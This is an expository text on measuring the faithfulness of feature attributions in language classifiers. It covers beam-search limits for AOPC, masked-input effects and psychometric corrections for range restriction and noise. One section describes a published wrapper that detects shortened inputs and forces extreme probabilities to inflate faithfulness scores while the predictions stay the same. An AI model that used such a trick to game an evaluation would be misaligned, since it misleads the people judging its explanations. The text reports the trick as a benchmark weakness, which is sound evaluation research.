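N features can be removed in N! orders, which is 24 for four features and 479,001,600 for twelve. Edin and colleagues therefore searched exhaustively only on texts of up to 12 features. An exact search doesn't have to test each order separately, because the model's output depends on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets, so an evaluator could run the model once on each subset and combine the stored outputs, though even this is infeasible with 50 features.

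For longer texts they use beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising. To find the upper limit with a beam of size B:

1. Remove each feature on its own and record the fall in output.
2. Keep the B removals with the largest falls.
3. Extend each of these with every remaining feature, run the model, and add the new fall to the running total.
4. Keep the B partial orderings with the highest totals, and repeat until no features are left.
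5. Divide the best total by N.

A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. For a text of N features and a beam of width B, the two searches together need about B·N² model runs. That is roughly 50,000 runs for 100 features and a beam of 5, compared with 100 for plain AOPC. On one A100 graphics processor, a text of that length took about a minute with BERT, and a text of 512 word pieces took about ten minutes. The evaluator has to find the limits only once for each model and dataset, and can reuse them for every attribution method.

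To choose the beam size B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits change by less than a preset amount twice in a row. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000, although its texts were fairly short. They suspect that some words in AG-News matter only when removed together, but they did not test this.

That could happen with another of their small models, whose output is 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. No single removal changes the output, so a beam of 1 must break a four-way tie. If it starts with x₃, it finds an upper limit of 0.40 instead of the true 0.60. The best explanation would then score (0.60 − 0.325) / (0.40 − 0.325) = 3.7. Beam search can underestimate the range but never overestimate it, so a rescaled score above 1 or below 0 is a sign that the beam is too small.

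### Results for twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models, each trained on one of five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST2 contain reviews, AG-News contains news articles sorted by topic, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. The researchers first searched every ordering for 339 short Yelp reviews. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be nearly the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

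They then scored eight attribution methods on longer texts, using 400 from SST2 and 1,000 from each of the other datasets. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
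|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, rescaling changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of models did not change. The SNLI and AG-News figures for models are less certain than the rest because only three of the twelve models were trained on each of those datasets.

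Rescaling cannot change the order of two explanations for a single input, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number. Shanklin and colleagues treat two faithfulness scores as equivalent if they differ only in this way. But rescaling can change which of two attribution methods has the better average over many inputs. Suppose method P beats method Q by 0.05 on a review whose best and worst attainable scores are 0.5 apart, and loses by 0.02 on one where they are 0.05 apart. P has the better raw average, but after rescaling it wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.4, so Q has the better rescaled average.

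Rescaling changed the results more on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that models ignore most words in a long text, so most removals have no effect and the limits move towards 0 and 1. Similarly, adding 96 irrelevant features to each of the two linear models raises the comprehensiveness of their correct attributions from 0.75 and 0.90 to 0.990 and 0.996, which leaves little difference between the models for rescaling to correct.

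Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method was DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers of a transformer. Its rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues hypothesise that attribution methods make simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, and that these assumptions hold poorly for this RoBERTa model. All eight methods did worse on it, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings.

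### Random explanations on the rescaled range

The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 could also arise because random explanations' rescaled scores differ between models. The table uses the two linear models, the model with "or" conditions, and a fourth model from Edin and colleagues that replaces each "or" with "and". The random average is the mean AOPC over all 24 orderings.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Random average | Random average, rescaled |
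|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Linear, one dominant weight | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| "Or" conditions | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| "And" conditions | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.6 is well above chance on the "or" model and below chance on the "and" model. An evaluator should therefore also rescale the random score and publish it beside the explanation's score, or replace the lower limit with the random average, so that 0 means chance and 1 means the best possible score. This second version also cancels compression.

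The two limits can also come from incompatible explanations. In the "or" model, an explanation that ranks the features x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁ has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, because x₁ and x₃ duplicate the evidence in x₂ and x₄. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the best explanation by sufficiency can be the opposite of the best by comprehensiveness, and argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of score by what the explanation is for. Evaluators who rescale the scores still have to make that choice.

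### Noise in a narrow range

Dividing by the range between the limits magnifies errors when that range is narrow, just as dividing by a small null difference does. The effect is usually stronger because the range is usually narrower than the null difference. The compressed four-feature model has a null difference of 0.03 but a range of 0.0075, so an error of 0.01 in its AOPC changes the rescaled score by 1.33, more than the whole scale. On the responsive model, the same error changes the score by 0.04.

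If a constant model's outputs contain a little noise, the rescaled score is no longer 0/0. The search finds the orderings that score highest and lowest because of the noise, and rescaling places every explanation between them. If the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the output, the rescaled scores average 0.5. A reader would take this for a mediocre explanation, even though the model's outputs vary only by noise.

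The evaluator should therefore set a minimum range in advance, as with the null difference, and publish the two limits, along with the number of inputs whose range fell below the minimum. Readers can then see whether a model's average comes from a few unusual texts.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

The best and worst attainable scores also depend on how the model responds to text with words missing, and its developer can change that response without affecting normal use. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a program wrapped around an ordinary classifier.

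The wrapper relies on the fact that shortened texts look different from complete ones. Hsia and colleagues took each training text in three forms: complete, reduced to its rationale, and with the rationale removed. They trained a second classifier, the case detector, to recognise which form it was given and which label the rationale was for. With two labels there are five cases. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model and attribution method, and the wrapper then followed three rules:

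- If the text is complete, return the original model's output.
- If the text is a rationale for a label, give that label a probability of 1.
- If the text is missing the rationale for a label, give that label a probability of 0.

Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on the full text, 0.8 on the rationale "like acting is great", and 0.4 on the remaining words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. With the wrapper, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The prediction and the rationale have not changed, but both scores are now the best possible for a prediction with a probability of 0.7.

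On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency improved less, because the original model was already confident when it saw only the rationale. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the score for random rationales rose from 0.10 to 0.75, far above the best score without the wrapper, 0.31. Some rows of the results are identical across datasets, which looks like a copying error, but comprehensiveness rises steeply in every row.

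The detector recognised 99 per cent of complete texts on average, so the wrapper occasionally changed the prediction for a complete text, and F1 on the reading-comprehension dataset fell by up to 1.1 points. Hsia and colleagues note that the method may fail if the shortened texts look like normal ones.

Rescaling does not prevent this, because the search for the limits runs on the same wrapped model. If the detector worked for every rationale length, removing words in the explanation's order would give the largest possible fall at each step. The explanation's score would then equal the upper limit, so its rescaled score would be 1.

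### Masked text unlike the training data

Ordinary models can also respond strangely to masked text without being designed to, because most of them saw little or no such text in training. The usual objection to deletion scores is that the output might fall because the text is unfamiliar, not because evidence is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the fall.

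Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If the evaluator masks the word, the model receives only a mask symbol that it never saw in training, so its output reflects its starting weights rather than anything it learned. Readers of a faithfulness score expect it to reflect what the model learned.

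The limits also depend on how the evaluator removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with a mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol. Edin and colleagues had to use an end-of-text marker for GPT-2, which has no mask symbol, and GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost equal. They suspect that the markers disrupted the output regardless of which words they replaced.

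The same problem arises with images. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose one feature has weight 0.4 and value 1, and another has weight 0.2 and value 5. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 0.4 and setting the second to zero changes it by 1.0, so the second looks more important. Adding noise to the first changes the output twice as much as adding the same noise to the second, so the first looks more important.

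Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information produced the images least like the training data. With most replacements, the classifier confidently named a class even when none of the original image was left. They propose generating, for each model, a replacement image that leaves the model's last internal layer at zero. This improved the trade-off between removing information and resembling the training data, but did not remove it.

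### Retraining, soft masking and training on masked text

Retraining the model on the shortened texts, as in ROAR, makes them familiar to it, but the scores then describe the retrained model rather than the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the retrained model can infer the correct label from the pattern of deletions.

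A related approach leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts. An explanation passes if the evaluator can predict the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues defeated one such test, EVAL-X, by highlighting the ten words in each review most typical of the predicted class. The evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass, even though they chose the words using no information about the classifier except its prediction.

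Soft masking, which Zhao and Aletras use for their soft scores, blanks out only part of each word's numerical representation. For a word with importance 0.6, soft comprehensiveness keeps about 40 per cent of its numbers, chosen at random, and soft sufficiency keeps about 60 per cent. This distinguishes explanations that pick the same words but weight them differently. The importance scores must lie between 0 and 1, so the result depends on how the evaluator scales them. Soft masking also doesn't remove the compression, because the falls in output are still multiplied by e.

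Training the model on masked text deals with the problem more directly. Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each text with at least half of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Comprehensiveness scores then fell sharply. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best rationales from their strongest search method scored 0.73 on the ordinary model and 0.48 on the one trained with masked text. These scores approximate the upper limit for each model, so much of the ordinary model's higher limit came from its reaction to unfamiliar text. LIME's score fell from 0.52 to 0.36 but rose from 71 to 76 per cent of the best score found, so the lower raw score need not mean that its explanations became less faithful.

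Madsen and colleagues masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of the texts in each training batch, and tested this method on 16 datasets. When every word was masked, conventionally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained on masked text did about as well as that guess. In a statistical test of the models' internal activity, masked texts were consistently similar to the training data only after this kind of training. Training on masked text did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data.

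Their results also support finding the limits by search. They scaled each explanation's score so that 100 per cent meant an immediate drop to the model's accuracy on fully masked text. On SST2, a beam search reached 187 per cent, because removing the evidence for one label made the model predict the other. An explanation can therefore score above the level set by fully masked text, even when the model was trained to handle such text.

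*F-Fidelity* (2024) builds on the same idea by adding a fine-tuning step before scoring, and reports better results than earlier measures on several types of data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also builds on it with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. This training prepares the model for the gaps left when an evaluator removes part of its input. Random gaps in training may still differ from the gaps an explanation creates, so an evaluator should repeat the statistical test with the words that each attribution method selects.

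Only those who train a model can choose to train it on masked text. A bank that already uses a conventionally trained credit model would have to replace it, and the new model's scores would not apply to loans the bank had refused using the old one.

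## Correcting correlations for restricted range and noise

An evaluator who cannot retrain a model can still correct some of its scores after measuring them. Dividing by the null difference or the attainable range corrects scores that average the changes in the model's output. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of the deleted words with the change in output, needs different corrections. A good explanation can get a low correlation if the evaluator tests too narrow a range of deletions or if the measured changes are noisy. Psychologists who study hiring and university admissions tests have long dealt with both problems and have a formula for each.

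### Range restriction in hiring

Suppose a company tests 500 applicants, hires the 100 with the highest scores, and correlates their scores with their job performance a year later. The people it hired all scored well, so most of the differences in their performance come from other things, such as experience or health. This makes the correlation lower than if the company had hired everyone. Psychologists call this range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

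Restricting the range can lower a correlation a lot. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, describe a study in which the American Air Force admitted everyone who took its selection test to the training course, whatever their score. The test's correlation with later results was 0.64 for the whole group, but only 0.18 for those who would normally have been admitted.

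Most employers cannot hire every applicant, so they estimate the missing correlation. Karl Pearson published the usual formula in 1903, and it became known as Thorndike's Case 2 after a psychologist who popularized it in 1949:

r_c = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, r_c is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of the test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Some papers define u as the inverse of this ratio, so that restriction makes it smaller than 1.

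Suppose r is 0.30, and the test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among applicants and 5 among those hired, so u is 2. If the company measures performance in units of its standard deviation among the people hired, the formula amounts to four steps:

1. Among the people hired, 5 extra points on the test go with 0.30 units of extra performance, or 0.06 units per point.
2. If the same slope holds for all applicants, differences in test scores produce a standard deviation of 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 in their performance.
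3. Other causes produce a variance of 1 − 0.30² = 0.91 among the people hired, and the formula assumes that they produce the same variance among all applicants.
4. The total variance is then 0.60² + 0.91 = 1.27, and the correlation is 0.60 / √1.27 = 0.53.

These steps assume that the company selected on one variable whose full spread it knows, that performance rises with the test score in a straight line, and that the variation due to other causes is the same at every score.

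Wiberg and Sundström checked the formula against a known answer. Swedish learner drivers normally have to pass a theory test before taking the practical one, but in a 2006 trial 2,254 people took the practical test whatever their theory result. The correlation between theory scores and driving faults was −0.28 for the whole group and −0.12 for the 1,535 who had passed the theory test. The standard deviation of the theory scores was 6.28 for the whole group and 3.05 for those who had passed, so u was 2.06. The formula gave a corrected correlation of −0.24, which recovered three quarters of the lost correlation.

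They also filled in the missing driving results with predictions and got −0.28, the exact answer, but probably by luck. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that single predictions of this kind lie exactly on a straight line, which makes a correlation look too strong. With the published figures, the missing scatter alone would turn −0.24 into about −0.29.

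### When the assumptions fail

Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, object that researchers rarely test the formula's assumptions. They cite a 1960 study in which the size of measurement errors varied with ability, apparently because some people were near the top or bottom of the scale. Pfaffel and colleagues answer this kind of objection by citing other studies in which corrected correlations were less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions failed. Both findings can be true because a correction that helps on average can still overshoot in a particular case.

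Selecting on a different variable calls for a different formula. Suppose an evaluator tests explanations only on the inputs where a model is most confident, which halves the standard deviation of confidence. Among the chosen inputs, total attribution correlates with the change in output at 0.30, confidence correlates with attribution at 0.5, and confidence correlates with the change in output at 0.4. Thorndike's Case 3, which uses all three correlations, gives:

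[0.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (2² − 1)] / [√(1 + 0.5² × 3) × √(1 + 0.4² × 3)] = 0.56

Case 2 would give only 0.38, because selecting on confidence narrows the spread of the attributions by much less than half. When selection uses several variables at once, researchers need a correction with more terms. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses one for medical students whom universities chose by both school grades and test scores.

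Neither formula suits a test that only records whether the model's answer changed. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Pfaffel and colleagues got more accurate results by filling in the missing outcomes many times, with random variation, and averaging the correlations.

### Range restriction in tests of explanations

In a test of explanations, deletions correspond to applicants. Suppose an evaluator deletes words only from the lower half of an attribution's ranking, to keep the texts readable. The total attribution of the deleted sets has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for sets drawn from all the words. The evaluator can calculate both figures without running the model, just as an employer knows every applicant's test score. The ratio u is therefore 2, and a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.53 if the assumptions hold.

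The correction's assumptions may not hold. Deleting important words can push a model into the flat part of its probability scale, so that output changes are no longer linearly related to attributions. Words that matter more may also interact more strongly. Plotting output changes against attributions would show a bend only within the tested range.

An evaluator can usually avoid the formula by testing the other deletions too. Schonemann and Heene similarly recommend that universities admit a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. That would be hard for a university, but running a model on a few hundred more texts takes little compute. Case 2 is mainly useful when the evaluator can no longer run the model, for instance when reanalysing a published study of a model that its developer has withdrawn.

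### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise makes a measurement vary for reasons unrelated to what it should measure. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that is signal:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the noise is random, it lowers a correlation by a predictable amount, which psychologists call attenuation. Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904, and Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives it in this form:

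true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measurement × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true output changes of a compressed model have a standard deviation of 0.003 across deletions, and the noise in measuring them has a standard deviation of 0.004. The reliability of the measured changes is 0.003² / (0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.36. If the attributions contain no noise, an explanation with a true correlation of 0.80 will have a measured correlation of about 0.80 × √0.36 = 0.48. Dividing 0.48 by √0.36 recovers the true correlation of 0.80.

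Some attributions also contain noise. LIME masks words at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. If LIME's reliability were 0.81, the observed correlation would drop further, to 0.80 × √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.43. Whether to correct for this second source of noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Dividing by the square root of both reliabilities estimates how faithful LIME would be if its scores were averaged over infinitely many runs, but a loan applicant sees only one run. Personnel psychologists face the same choice. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for hiring tests that are corrected for noise in the job performance ratings but not in the tests, since an employer has to use the test as it is. An evaluator of explanations can likewise correct for noise in the output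 changes but not in the attributions.

### Why compression needs the noise correction

Compression alone doesn't change a correlation, but noise of a fixed size weakens the measured correlation more as the signal shrinks. The table keeps the noise at 0.004 and the true correlation at 0.80, and starts with a responsive model whose output changes have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Scale factor | Signal SD | Reliability | Observed correlation |
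|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

An evaluator who compared the first and third models without a correction would conclude that the third had much worse explanations. Some noise stays the same size when the outputs vary less. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, an evaluator has to estimate them by sampling answers. With 100 samples, the standard error for a probability of 0.96 is about 0.02, and reducing it to 0.004 takes 2,400 samples. Noise from randomly chosen replacement words, however, passes through the model, so compression may shrink it along with the signal and lower the correlation less.

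Case 2 overestimates the correlation here, although it can look like the right correction because the compressed model's output changes cover a narrow range. With u set to 0.1 / 0.003 = 33, it turns the observed 0.48 into a correlation above 0.99, when the true value is 0.80. The formula assumes that a wider range would increase the signal but not the variation that the explanation misses. In a compressed model, part of that missed variation is real model behaviour, which would grow along with the signal if the outputs spread out again, but Case 2 treats it as noise.

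The right correction therefore depends on why the range is narrow:

| Cause | Effect on the correlation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator chose deletions by their attribution | Too low | Test the others, or use Case 2 |
| The evaluator chose inputs by another variable | Usually too low | Test the others, or use Case 3 |
| Compression without noise | None | None needed |
| Compression with noise of a fixed size | Too low | Average more runs, or use the noise correction |
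| Saturation | Depends on how far the relation bends | Use log-odds |
| Constant output | Undefined, or near 0 if there is noise | None |

When an evaluator corrects for both range and noise, the order matters. Suppose r is 0.30, u is 2, and the reliability of the output changes is 0.36 among the tested deletions. Correcting for noise first gives 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.50, and Case 2 then raises this to 0.76. Applying Case 2 first gives 0.53, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 0.89. This is too high because 0.36 is the reliability among the tested deletions, and the full range has more signal with the same noise. The variance of the measured changes grows by a factor of 1.27 over the full range, so their reliability becomes 1 − 0.64 / 1.27 = 0.50. Dividing 0.53 by the square root of that reliability gives 0.76 again. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses the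 same adjustment for managers' ratings of employees.

### Estimating reliability

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to measure every output change twice. The correlation between the two runs, across deletions, is the reliability of a single run. Subtracting one run from the other removes the signal and doubles the noise variance, so the noise variance is half the variance of the differences. In the example, the differences would have a variance of 0.000032, so the noise variance is 0.000016. A single run has a total variance of 0.000025, which makes the reliability 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

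With more runs, the evaluator can use split halves. Suppose the evaluator measures each change ten times, averages the first five and the last five separately, and correlates the two sets of averages. In the example this correlation would be about 0.74. It describes an average of five runs, so the evaluator converts it into the reliability of all ten with a standard formula:

reliability of the whole = 2 × correlation of the halves / (1 + correlation of the halves) = 1.48 / 1.74 = 0.85

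Averaging the ten runs also leaves only a small correction to make. The average has a reliability of 0.85, so the true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.74. If the extra runs are feasible, this is safer than measuring once and dividing the observed correlation by 0.6.

The repeated runs must differ in whatever the evaluator regards as noise. Many classifiers give the same output each time they receive the same text, so repeating a run unchanged would suggest a reliability of 1. Each run needs new replacement words if the choice of those words is a source of noise, and a different prompt wording if the exact wording should not matter.

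Agreement between runs is not a substitute for the correlation between them. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, point out that a rule can be perfectly consistent by labelling everything 1. A model with constant output also agrees perfectly across runs, but the correlation between its runs is undefined because its outputs don't vary. With a little noise, the correlation between runs would be close to 0, and dividing any chance correlation by the square root of that value would make it large.

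The evaluator also has to estimate reliability separately for each model. In the table above, the same noise gives a reliability of 0.998 for the responsive model and 0.06 for the compressed one, so using the first value to correct the compressed model's correlation would leave it almost unchanged.

### Large corrections

Any correction that enlarges a correlation also enlarges its errors. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 deletions and finds a correlation of 0.30. The table applies Case 2 to this correlation and to both ends of its 95 per cent confidence interval, assuming u is known exactly.

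| u | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.05 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.12 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.23 to 0.99 |

The data are compatible with a correlation of 0.23, even though the corrected value of 0.95 suggests an excellent explanation. If the evaluator had found 0.25 instead of 0.30, a u of 10 would still give 0.93, but with an interval from −0.29 to 0.98. The interval before correction already included zero, and the correction cannot change that. Pfaffel and colleagues also note that the formula generally becomes less accurate as selection gets harsher and as the true correlation gets weaker.

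Schonemann and Heene give an example from a report on the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. In a biology department with 15 students, a combination of test scores and earlier grades had a correlation of 0.363 with later grades. Correcting for restricted range raised it to 0.84, which looks almost conclusive. But the uncorrected correlation was weaker than the correlation of about 0.46 that fitting three predictors to 15 students produces when none of the predictors is related to the outcome.

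The noise correction can give impossible values. In one of Moss's examples, two questionnaires on how 488 schoolchildren saw themselves correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. Moss argues that sampling error explains this value just as well as the questionnaires measuring the same thing would, and calculates a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 1.

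The usual practice of treating the reliabilities as known understates this uncertainty. Moss simulated samples of 50 to 400 people and found that the standard 95 per cent interval contained the true correlation only 82 per cent of the time on average, and least often in small samples. Moss's own method also allows for errors in the reliabilities, and its intervals can be very wide. For an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 people, the corrected correlation is 0.40 and the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.996.

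An evaluator should publish the uncorrected correlation, the reliability or u, and the corrected interval together. If the interval covers most of the scale, more runs or a wider range of deletions would help, unlike a different formula.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Personnel psychologists have used these corrections for decades and still disagree about when to apply them. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized research on hiring methods and put the corrected correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that this figure and many others were too high, and lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests to 0.31. In their revised estimates, structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42.

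In their 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues objected to how earlier summaries had estimated u, not to the formulas. The summaries had taken u from one kind of study and applied it to another. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants, and the employer often uses the results to decide whom to hire, which can restrict the range severely. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already work for the employer. The employer probably hired them on some other basis, so Sackett and colleagues expect the restriction to be small. Usually only predictive studies report the spread of scores among applicants, but about 80 per cent of the studies were concurrent. Using the predictive figure for every study therefore corrected most of them too much. Sackett and colleagues proposed a "principle of conservative estimation", which is to make no correction without a sound estimate of how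 restricted the range was.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged this advice, as did other critics. They argued that concurrent studies can also have severely restricted ranges, and that a deliberately conservative estimate is still biased. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the reply from Sackett's side, accepts that severe restriction can occur in concurrent studies but considers it uncommon. It also endorses correcting whenever researchers have the necessary information.

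Much of the argument is about the value of u. Hunter estimated that the spread of ability scores among employees in a typical study was 0.67 times the spread among applicants, which makes u about 1.5. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, repeated the calculation on newer data from about 38,000 people who took the same test, adjusting for the narrower range of people who apply for any one job. They found that applicants' scores were only 6 per cent more spread out than employees'. For the older data, they used a later reanalysis and got a ratio of 0.86, which makes u about 1.16. Case 2 would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with Hunter's ratio and to 0.29 with the ratio of 0.86.

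They also cite a 1984 review that reported results separately for each kind of study. Ability tests had an average observed correlation with performance of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer used it. Their argument predicts this order, although the kinds of study may have differed in other ways.

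Later evidence also suggests that the old corrections were too large. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, attribute overcorrection to using national figures for the spread of ability instead of figures for recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. The corrected figure cannot settle the dispute, because the paper corrected only the predictive studies for restricted range, the practice the critics reject.

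An evaluator of explanations who estimated u on one model or dataset and applied it to another would repeat the disputed practice. The correction needs to be based on the inputs and deletions the evaluator used, and on a record of how the evaluator chose them.

A more basic objection is that nobody should correct for restricted range at all. Schoen's *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* calls using corrected figures for selection "a dubious practice" and argues that restricted ranges are part of the real world. Sackett and colleagues answer that an employer wants to know how well a test would work on applicants, which data on the people already hired cannot show directly. For explanations, too, whether to correct depends on the intended use. If a bank's customers are all similar, the uncorrected correlation shows how well the explanations work for that bank. A bank with more varied customers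 would need the correlation corrected for the wider range.

### Similar problems in AI evaluation

Psychologists developed these corrections for people's test scores, so it is an inference that they also apply to faithfulness correlations. The algebra works for any correlation that meets the stated assumptions, but evaluators would have to check those assumptions for each model. Researchers already use the noise correction elsewhere in AI evaluation.

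Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 versions of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 language models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict that student's answers to six others. The answers came from 272 Taiwanese students. The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the questionnaires but overstated how strong the correlations were. For example, if loneliness and low mood were correlated in the students' answers, they were more strongly correlated in the models' predictions.

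Noise could have caused this exaggeration, because careless or inconsistent answers lower the correlations among real students. Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations using Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently people answer the questions within one questionnaire. The exaggeration shrank, but in models with at least 7 billion parameters, the predicted correlations were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the corrected human ones. This ruled out noise as the whole explanation, which did not require a precise corrected value.

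Restricted range also affects tests of software that predicts how people will rate the quality of sound or images. In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) simulated 1,000 cases with a correlation of 0.80 and divided them into thirds by score. The correlations within the thirds differed greatly from the overall correlation. If scores are normally distributed, running the Case 2 formula backwards gives a correlation of about 0.31 in the middle third, down from 0.80 overall.

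Ragano and colleagues proposed a different score instead of correcting the correlation. It ignores pairs of recordings or images whose human ratings are too close to tell apart, and counts how often the software ranks the remaining pairs in the right order. An evaluator could do the same with deletions, counting how often the attribution correctly ranks pairs whose output changes clearly differ.

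On a compressed model, few usable pairs may be left. With a signal of 0.003 and noise of 0.004, two measured changes must differ by about 0.011 to be distinguishable at the usual 95 per cent level. If signal and noise are both normally distributed, only about 12 per cent of pairs differ by that much, and noise alone would make 5 per cent differ that much. Averaging ten runs of each deletion lowers the threshold to 0.0035 and raises the share of usable pairs to about 45 per cent.

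## Handling scores at a ceiling or floor

A test that is too easy can give the same score to people of different ability. Suppose four people would score 8, 10, 12 and 15 if a test had enough hard questions, but the highest possible mark is 10. The test records 8, 10, 10 and 10. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, or a floor effect when the marks pile up at the bottom. It differs from hiring only the best-scoring applicants, because the employer still knows their exact scores. Neither the Case 2 formula nor dividing by a range can undo a ceiling effect, because any rescaling leaves the three tens equal.

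Faithfulness scores have true ceilings when an evaluator records only whether the answer changed, caps a score at 1, or works with rounded probabilities. Saturation is milder because nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.9997 and 0.982, are still different numbers, so an evaluator can recover the evidence behind them.

### Half the evidence, two different scores

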